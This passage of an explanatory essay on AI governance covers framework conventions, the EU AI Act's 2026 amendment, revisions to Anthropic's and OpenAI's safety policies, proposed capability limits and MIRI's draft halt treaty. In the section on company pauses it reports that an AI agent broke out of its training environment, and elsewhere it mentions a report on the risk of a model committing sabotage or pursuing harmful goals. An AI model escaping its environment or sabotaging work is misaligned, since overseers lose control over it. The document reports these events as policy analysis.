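The Council of Europe's treaty is only one way to design a framework convention. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas compare such conventions with separate treaties on individual AI problems. A separate treaty can be precise, but it covers one issue and creates no process for dealing with the next. A framework convention provides that process, but its first duties are usually vague.

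They favor a hybrid convention that would cover a wide range of AI issues but include specific duties, and ways to carry them out, wherever states already agree. Governments would leave only the disputed subjects for later protocols. The Council of Europe's treaty has the wide scope but few of the specific duties. Its negotiators could not use the hybrid model to settle how to treat companies, because they disagreed on that issue.

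Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a more demanding version. Their convention would set three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. Governments would adopt it together with a protocol on safety and security, which could sort AI into four levels:

1. Low-risk AI would need no international rules.
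2. Higher-risk AI would need a license based on common safety standards.
3. Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI.
4. Nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed.

The protocol could also create a council to make political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a body to settle disputes. A core group of countries could start it, but it should eventually apply everywhere. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want governments to adopt a first version as soon as possible and improve it over time, because they think dangerous systems could arrive within a few years.

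Negotiating the convention and protocol together would avoid a long wait between general aims and specific duties. But a country with a leading AI company would have to let an international body decide from the start which of that company's projects could go ahead, without the earlier steps that might build confidence in such a body. The proposal has the two-part form of the ozone treaties but not their shallow beginning, so it depends much less on premise 3, that parties later raise the terms, and much more on governments accepting deep commitments at once.

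Cass-Beggs and colleagues also give a reason to settle some terms early. Governments are more likely to promise to share the profits from advanced AI before anyone knows who will earn them. The same could be true of safety limits, since a country that already has the most capable model knows what it would give up.

### The AI Act's tools for updating

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses like screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. The Commission's original 2021 proposal didn't include this chapter. Parliament and the member governments added it during negotiations.

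The act gives the Commission several ways to update the rules. One is the delegated act, which lets the Commission change certain parts of a law unless Parliament or the member governments object. The Commission can add a high-risk use this way if it falls in an area the law already covers, such as employment. It can also remove a use, but only if this would not lower the overall level of protection. Banning a new practice requires a new law.

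The rules for the most capable models depend partly on computing power. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, one-tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in this group, and the Commission can add a dangerous model below the threshold. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold by delegated act, whereas officials could only raise the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

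As passed in 2024, the AI Act also requires the Commission to check the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. A full evaluation is due by August 2029 and every four years after that. Five years is a long time in a field that has changed so much since 2024, and the act's biggest revision so far came before the first full evaluation.

The requirements for general-purpose models are broad, so a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet them. Experts completed it in July 2025 after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. Most of the leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

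The code is easier to revise than a law, but it has less legal force than a harmonized standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally recognized. Companies that follow such a standard are legally presumed to comply. The Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's guide *AI Act* (2025).

### What the 2026 amendment changed

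In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. That November the Commission proposed a delay and measures to reduce paperwork in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). In March 2026 Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament's members added fixed dates so companies would know when the rules started, and supported a ban on apps that produce fake nude images.

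Parliament and the member governments then agreed on a final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The amendment went from proposal to entry into force in just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original act.

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
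|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Duties start August 2, 2026 | Duties start December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties start August 2, 2027 | Duties start August 2, 2028 |
| AI in machinery | The act's high-risk duties apply directly | Most no longer apply directly; the Commission must add similar ones to the machinery law by August 2028 |
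| Training staff to understand AI | Companies must try to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Companies must support learning, but need not guarantee any level |
| Marking AI-generated content | Duty starts August 2, 2026 | Systems already on sale get four more months |
| Sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | AI systems for making them banned from December 2, 2026 |

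The new ban covers apps designed to make such material. It can also cover a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it and the company lacks reasonable safeguards.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which could take some AI features in products out of the high-risk group, and simplified paperwork for small and medium-sized companies. But it gave the Commission's AI Office more authority over systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, including powers to inspect premises and impose fines. Central enforcement could strengthen the rules in practice if the office gets enough staff.

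The amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a binding EU decision. According to the amendment's preamble, this approval is unnecessary because the codes have limited legal effect. The Commission will still judge whether a code is adequate, but a voluntary code can no longer gain formal status this way.

The amendment did not reduce the main duties on frontier developers. Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) that those duties had applied since August 2025 and that the EU could enforce them from August 2, 2026, as planned. These duties matter more for the risk of losing control of a frontier model than the postponed rules on hiring and credit do.

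The 16-month delay to the high-risk rules, though, will have effects after it ends, because a system already on the market when the rules start is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes its design. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to employers for years without meeting the requirements. Many AI products change often enough to lose this exemption, but the exemption still gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and put off major changes.

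The amendment also affects how the EU will carry out the Council of Europe's treaty. When the EU ratified the treaty in May 2026, it declared that it would use the AI Act to apply the treaty's duties to companies. Two months later, it postponed much of the act's protection against unfair decisions by AI. It could do so without asking the other parties to the treaty, because the act is its own law. The postponement did not break the treaty, which was not in force and sets few precise requirements.

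### Who can loosen the rules

In Watson's model, described earlier, reliable partners do well if they can commit to a schedule for raising the stakes. The AI Act contained such a schedule. Its bans applied first, then the duties on general-purpose models, and then most of the high-risk rules. But a legislature cannot fully commit itself, because a later majority can change the dates.

Changing an EU law is easier than changing a treaty that requires unanimity. Once the Commission has made a proposal, it needs a majority in Parliament and the support of at least 55% of member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single government can block it. This let the EU quickly ban a new kind of abuse and also delay the high-risk rules before any company had to follow them.

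Rules that have not yet started are especially easy to delay. Companies can already estimate what compliance will cost, while the people the rules would protect have not yet benefited. But the EU has also weakened a duty already in force, the requirement to train staff, after it had applied for more than a year.

Even after the amendment, the AI Act is much stricter than the Council of Europe's treaty, with binding requirements for companies, fines and an office that can investigate. If the EU had begun with rules as general as the treaty's, there would have been less to postpone, but nothing in either case suggests that it would have reached today's level of regulation sooner. The AI Act is therefore evidence that ambitious rules can be weakened and still be stronger than rules that started out modest.

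### Were the old deadlines unworkable?

Supporters of the amendment argue that it fixed an unworkable timetable. High-risk systems must meet general requirements, such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight, and companies need technical standards to turn these into specific tests. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, two months after most of the high-risk rules had been due to start. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

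This is a good reason for some delay. Companies could legally have complied without the standards, but they would have had to guess what regulators would accept and might have had to redo the work later. Small companies would have found this hardest. A rule that nobody knows how to follow or enforce may also protect people less than it appears to.

Late standards do not explain every change. They had little to do with the weaker duty to train staff, which the EU justified mainly by the cost of the original duty to smaller companies. They also do not require an exemption for unchanged products that companies launch during the extra 16 months. The EU could have delayed the rules and still given those products a later deadline.

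In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the amendment for the opposite reason, arguing that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU delayed the rules without fixing this. If Raposo is right, the high-risk rules will be no easier to follow in December 2027, and companies will again ask for relief.

The new dates are fixed, whether or not the remaining standards are ready. The amendment's preamble says the Commission should have guidance and standards in place in time, but nothing happens automatically if it doesn't. The first delay could also make a second more likely. Companies that expect the EU to postpone the rules again have less reason to prepare, and if enough of them wait, they could truthfully say in 2027 that they are not ready.

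## Company safety commitments and their revisions

An AI company can rewrite its safety policy as soon as its leaders agree, whereas the EU could postpone its AI rules only with the support of Parliament and most member governments. A dozen companies had published safety policies by the end of 2025, and lawmakers have turned parts of them into legal duties. But companies have dropped promises that were becoming hard to keep, including Anthropic's commitment to pause.

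### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai.

The companies pledged to test their models by attacking them as a malicious user would, and to protect model weights from theft. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), they also promised to publish policies on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each policy had to state what level of risk would be intolerable and how the company would stay below it. The companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

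The commitments were weaker than they sound because each company chose its own thresholds, tests and safeguards. Governments had hoped to work on shared thresholds before the Paris summit, but the summit did not produce any. A company could therefore keep its promise by setting a threshold that none of its models would soon reach. The commitments were also voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

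Four more companies joined after the summit, and 12 of the 20 had published a policy by December 2025, according to an independent count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai were among those that had not, ten months after the deadline. Most of the 12 were roughly on time, since METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from soon after the deadline, already included at least 11 of them. One of them, Elon Musk's company xAI, had published only a draft and then missed its own deadline for a final version.

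Companies mostly report on their own compliance, so it is harder to know how well they have followed their policies. Anthropic published an unusually detailed review of its first year under the policy it had adopted. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left some standard techniques out of other tests, and designed the tests in one area without the safety margin its policy described. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Developers did worse on an earlier promise to let governments test models before release. Four had agreed to this in 2023, but three had not yet given Britain's safety institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

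### If-then commitments

Most of these policies rely on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability, the company must have stated safeguards in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains a typical example. The "if" is a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The "then" is a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The model must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and its weights must be well protected against thieves who are not working for a state. Anthropic applied the rule in four steps:

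1. Check whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one that went through full testing.
2. If so, test whether it is clearly below the threshold.
3. If the tests cannot show this, treat the model as having crossed the threshold.
4. Put the ASL-3 safeguards in place before release, and check that the model does not need even stronger ones.

The third step mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out the danger. It also added software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for help with such weapons. Nine months later, Anthropic still could not tell how dangerous its models were. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone build a weapon (Anthropic, 2026). Laboratory studies could provide better evidence, but they took so long that stronger models were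 available before the studies finished.

If-then commitments suit a strategy of starting small. They require little at first, so companies will accept them early, and they become stricter as models improve, without renegotiation. But a company that controls the policy can change the threshold or the promised response before a model reaches the threshold.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The table is based mainly on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

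| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels with required safeguards; an implied duty to pause if safeguards fell behind | – |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed test methods; a broader exception for when rivals lack safeguards |
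| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programs; two thresholds for automated AI research instead of one | Promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time models reached the current one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | – | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop any sophisticated insider |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; a public list of safety goals; promises that depend on what rivals do | The implied duty to pause; a duty to protect future models against theft by states |
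| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer threshold for automated research; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause | – |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Power for the company's trustees to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | – |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | – |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Public notice of each redaction in a risk report | Fully unredacted reports for at least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff |

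Several promises changed shortly before they would have mattered. In 2023, Anthropic committed to writing its ASL-4 measures before any model reached ASL-3. Two months before it activated ASL-3, it dropped a related promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It still had not defined the ASL-4 safeguards when it activated ASL-3. That same month, it changed its commitment on theft by insiders, explaining that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, not from a few employees who might steal it.

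The rules on automated research changed in a similar way. If a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the 2025 policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. On February 10, 2026, the company said its newest model had not reached this threshold, but that this was increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, but it no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

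Anthropic has even changed what it means by "catastrophic." Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The July 2026 version of its policy refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilization of global systems.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's old policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, so the company would have had to stop if its safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that this commitment always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only extreme emergencies, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global disaster. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of the same capability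 thresholds without equivalent protection.

Anthropic's main reason for the 2026 change was that total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness. Some future safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic said that defining them loosely enough to make compliance easy would have defeated their purpose.

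The old policy also put Anthropic's staff under pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had could have forced the company to stop work. A risk report with no automatic penalty makes it easier to be candid, but the company also faces fewer consequences if it ignores the report's findings.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some decided that no company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, think Anthropic let people believe its commitment to pause was more binding than it was. They expect the change to make the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and fear that rivals will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would have been a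 credible warning to the world because it would have cost Anthropic money.

Even so, they came to view the new version more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and the risk reports cover models the company uses internally as well as those it sells. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances or when the trustees ask for one.

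The early policies helped produce binding rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and Europe later required large developers to publish safety frameworks. This supports premise 3 of the argument for starting small, that modest terms grow stronger. However, the California and New York laws included the policies' duty to publish a plan but left out the duty to stop if the plan failed.

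### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, explicitly depend on rivals in April 2025. The framework has two main thresholds. OpenAI will not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Under the new clause, OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to:

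- confirm that the danger from other systems had really changed
- say publicly that it was making an adjustment
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's

OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes among frontier developers. Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, objected to it. Another critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

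The limit on added risk could fail even if every company applied it honestly. Suppose a reckless developer has created a 3% chance of catastrophe, and five others each find that relaxing their safeguards would add 0.2 percentage points. Each could call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk to about 4%. OpenAI itself judges whether it meets this limit. Anthropic's policy now requires the company's board and trustees to approve any risk report that relies heavily on this kind of comparison.

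Anthropic also added a promise to match its competitors' protections, and to delay its own models until it does, if it has clear evidence that every competitor close to building a highly capable model can make a strong case for that model's safety. It will also delay if it has a significant lead and cannot show that the risk is contained. "Highly capable" here means roughly a model that could replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

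These promises fit the earlier example of two companies that would each test if the other did, but they do not require either company to go first. If two evenly matched companies adopted Anthropic's terms and neither had strong safeguards, neither would have to delay, but if one improved its safeguards and could prove it, the other would have to follow. Better verification would therefore make these promises more useful, even with the same wording.

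### Changing a promise alone

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees. Nobody outside the company has a vote. This let Anthropic publish five versions between February and July 2026, while the Council of Europe's treaty had not yet taken effect. It also let Anthropic remove the pause without asking the companies, officials or employees who had relied on it.

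Requiring rivals' consent for revisions can make a company keep a promise it would otherwise revise. Suppose the company would lose 10 units of value by keeping the promise, 15 by breaking it openly and losing trust, and only 4 by revising it in advance with a published explanation. It would then revise the promise. If revision required the consent of rivals and they refused, the company would keep the promise, because it would lose less than by breaking it.

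The same rule would also bind the company to a promise that turned out to be useless. A company that foresaw this would promise less from the start. Anthropic might never have included an implied pause in its 2023 policy if competitors or a regulator could have enforced it. Policies that a company can change alone may therefore start with stronger terms than a treaty would, but those terms are least reliable when following them would hurt the company.

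Company safety commitments also do little to reassure rivals. In the two-company example, waiting made sense only if each company thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to wait too. A policy that a company can rewrite next month gives its rival little reason to be that confident.

The law can partly limit a company's freedom to revise its commitments. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework and explain important changes, but not to get permission for them. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that sometimes go beyond the law, so a company might be able to weaken those extra promises without changing its legal framework.

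### What the employees asked for

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted a way to slow down together. The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, launched with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the number later reached 1,224.

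The letter's signers argued that society might need the option to buy time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They asked only for help building the tools for a slowdown, and did not name the tools or say when anyone should use them. Fortune (2026) described the letter's language as careful and slightly vague.

The US government had already shown that it could hold back a single American company, first through export controls on Anthropic and then by making OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. There were still no tools for slowing every leading developer at once, including those in China. Developing such tools would require little sacrifice from the signers' employers, so the letter was a modest first step, but it could later support a much stricter agreement.

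Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI soon provided a partial counterexample. After an AI agent broke out of its training environment, the company, by its own account, temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost". A company can evidently stop for a while after an alarming incident, but this does not show that it could sustain a long pause.

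### Limits that rise with safeguards

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to keep building AI without giving up human control. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

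This is an if-then commitment that several companies would share. It would avoid a weakness of the EU's timetable, because the duties would take effect when a model reached the capability instead of on a fixed date. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

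OpenAI suggested tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

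OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though they gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computing power, so these models can fall below fixed computing thresholds like the ones in American law.

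A limit could also become urgent quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If companies had set a limit 0.05 below the loss of their best model, they would have had more than two years to prepare the safeguards at the old pace, but less than four months at the new one.

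Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. This was a small case of the reciprocity that supporters of modest first steps hope for, since one company revealed something valuable and a rival did the same within two weeks. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected to using loss by itself as the basis for a limit:

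- It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.
- Companies could easily game it. For example, a developer might hold useful data back from pretraining and add it later, so that the model looked weaker when its loss was measured.
- It would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not count.

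These objections apply to the measure, and Kaplan supports the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. Companies could combine loss with tests of finished models, though such tests have the same ambiguity that caused problems with Anthropic's own thresholds. OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, but companies would also need a common text that they all kept out of their training data.

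A better measure would not determine who could change the limits. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, each company would adopt the common limits individually and commit not to cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Each company could then revise its own commitment when a rival caught up, unless they also agreed that raising a limit required the consent of the others or of an outside evaluator.

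## Proposals that reject a modest start

OpenAI's proposed limits would let models keep improving as long as safeguards kept pace. Some researchers instead want governments to halt progress first and allow more only after scientists have solved the main safety problems.

### A halt from the first day

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a detailed agreement of this kind in 2025. It aims to prevent superintelligence, AI far smarter than people, until developers can build it safely. That could take decades. The United States and China would lead, and other countries would join or come under pressure to. The main terms are:

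- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, one-hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Within 120 days, members must move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities that inspectors can visit.
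- Members must ban research that would make frontier AI more capable or the agreement harder to enforce.
- A country that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.
- Members may answer a dangerous project anywhere with sanctions and, as a last resort, limited military strikes.

People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025, but even companies well behind the frontier would have to stop training new ones at their current scale. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit.

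The limits on training and on clusters work together. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A developer using a cluster small enough to escape monitoring therefore couldn't quickly break the training ban.

### Checking a compute limit

MIRI's researchers would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Computing power is easier to control because it depends on expensive chips that only a few companies make. Inspectors would have to find the existing chips, track new ones and check how they are all used.

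*International Agreements on AI Safety* ranks the available methods by feasibility. Customs and financial records come first, followed by remote sensing, such as satellite images of data centers and measurements of their power use. Inspections are third, and devices built into the chips are last. The easier methods can locate a data center, but they reveal little about whether it is training a new model or running an old one. MIRI's draft would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access at first, and replace some visits with tamper-resistant chips once engineers had developed them.

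In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Leicht's earlier objection was that suspicious governments would not accept the results. Both could be right, because a method can work well and still require more access than a government will allow.

Research is harder to monitor than chips, because a new idea doesn't need a data center. The version of the rules in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, on the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, restricts five kinds of research:

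- better methods for building frontier models
- training methods that work across scattered sites or on consumer hardware
- kinds of AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international agency would decide which projects to ban and which to monitor. Members could not fund, publish or teach the banned ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Monitored training runs could use only approved techniques, and an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of banned research.

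### Why the authors reject partial measures

Scher and colleagues argue that each weaker plan leaves a way around it. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody stopped developers elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. If owners registered their chips voluntarily, each government would assume the other was hiding some.

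A limit on computing power alone would also weaken over time. According to an estimate cited in the proposal, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce what had once taken 9 × 10²⁴. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered roughly two years' worth of savings at once. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

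The same trend makes delay risky. With each year of progress, inspectors need to watch smaller clusters, until ordinary consumer computers might be enough to train a dangerous model. Meanwhile, companies sell more chips and governments may build secret data centers. If a dangerous model is trained before a ban takes effect, governments would also have to control who runs it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

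MIRI's researchers wanted to halt development before AI could automate much of AI research, but some of that automation may already have happened. In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the estimate is right, an agreement signed now might need the limits on running models that the 2025 draft was designed to avoid.

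These arguments show that partial measures would not prevent superintelligence indefinitely, but such measures could still be worthwhile. Scher and colleagues themselves say that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, even if it was not long enough. A two-year delay could also be valuable if safety researchers used it well.

Their proposal also has large drawbacks, which they acknowledge. It would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Someone who thought it was one in ten thousand would probably reject a halt lasting decades.

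### Even a strict agreement needs updating

The numbers in MIRI's draft are guesses, and its authors expect them to change. A technical body would test the models that members were still allowed to train, and use the results to revise the compute thresholds, the size of monitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. In an emergency, the body's director could change these limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the Council.

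*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the plan, would instead let a 15-member council approve an emergency change by majority vote if it had not reached consensus within 24 hours. No single country could block a stricter limit, but neither the United States nor China could be sure of blocking a looser one.

A veto does less damage to a treaty that starts strict. In the earlier example of three countries, starting with a weak agreement let the least willing country keep it weak. With a strict treaty, the same rule would let the most cautious government keep the limit low. But if banned research continued in secret, the same limit would allow more capable models every year, and a government that benefited could veto lowering it.

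### Three other ambitious proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same limit of 10²⁴ operations two years before MIRI did. Developers of models between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations would have to show that they were following safety rules. Countries would report their large collections of chips and meet at least once a year to review the limit. Given the threefold yearly trend, countries would have needed to cut the limit to about 10²³ by late 2025 just to hold capabilities steady.

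Miotti's treaty was less complete than MIRI's. It required countries to negotiate in good faith to create an agency to verify compliance, but did not create one itself. The partial test ban also left a crucial step to later talks, though Miotti's treaty would have banned the most dangerous work in the meantime. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes a later plan that Miotti co-wrote, which would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models.

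*Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposed that countries jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is not limited to particular tasks. As a first step, every member of the United Nations would ratify a "Benevolent AGI Treaty". A UN agency would then run a single global project, modeled on the International Space Station, and share the benefits equally.

They also proposed a watchdog that could shut down unlawful projects, but thought governments were less likely to create one, because people unite more easily around building something than around forbidding it. But the joint project would need something like the watchdog, since any country that expected to win the race would have a reason to continue its own program. Requiring every UN member to ratify the treaty would also let a single government hold it up.

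Their paper warns of a danger in starting with transparency. They cite a 2013 model of an AI race in which teams took more risks when they knew more about one another's progress. They thought this danger would apply only if countries were still seeking an advantage, as they would be under a modest agreement that had them share information but let the race continue.

The conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* is less restrictive than the others. It would require audits of developers' models, security and management above a compute threshold, which government AI safety institutes would set and revise. Development could continue unless the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, in which case the host country would have to pause the work.

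| Proposal | What it would require at the start | What it would leave for later |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent AGI Treaty, 2018 | Ratification by all UN members; AI as a shared public good | The rules and methods for the joint project |
| Global compute cap, 2023 | No models above 10²⁴ operations | An agency to verify compliance |
| Conditional treaty, 2025 | Audits above a threshold; a pause if the risk is unacceptable | The threshold and the tests |
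| MIRI agreement, 2025 | No new training above 10²⁴ operations; tracked chips; restricted research | Technical details and revised limits |

The conditional treaty would give up fewer of AI's benefits, but it depends on tests that can identify a dangerous model. The proposal acknowledges that no one yet knows how to make such tests reliable and complete. It would require developers to convince the institutes that a model was safe enough. If the institutes applied this strictly while tests remained poor, the treaty could become a halt in practice. If they gave developers the benefit of the doubt, it could become little more than a reporting rule.

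### Agreeing on the aim first

Some supporters of a treaty want governments to agree first on a strong aim, that nobody builds superintelligence until it is clearly safe, and then negotiate the thresholds, inspections and other details. Countries often begin trade talks similarly, with a shared goal but no final text. On this view, uncertainty about the rules is no reason to delay negotiations, and officials could use the aim to decide how to update the rules when developers found loopholes.

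Supporters of this approach cite the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement as a warning. Governments decided to negotiate it in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and adopted it in May 2025. Under the agreement, countries promise to cooperate on prevention, medical supplies and funding, but each stays in control of its own health policy. Supporters blame this weakness on the lack of a shared vision of what the agreement should achieve.

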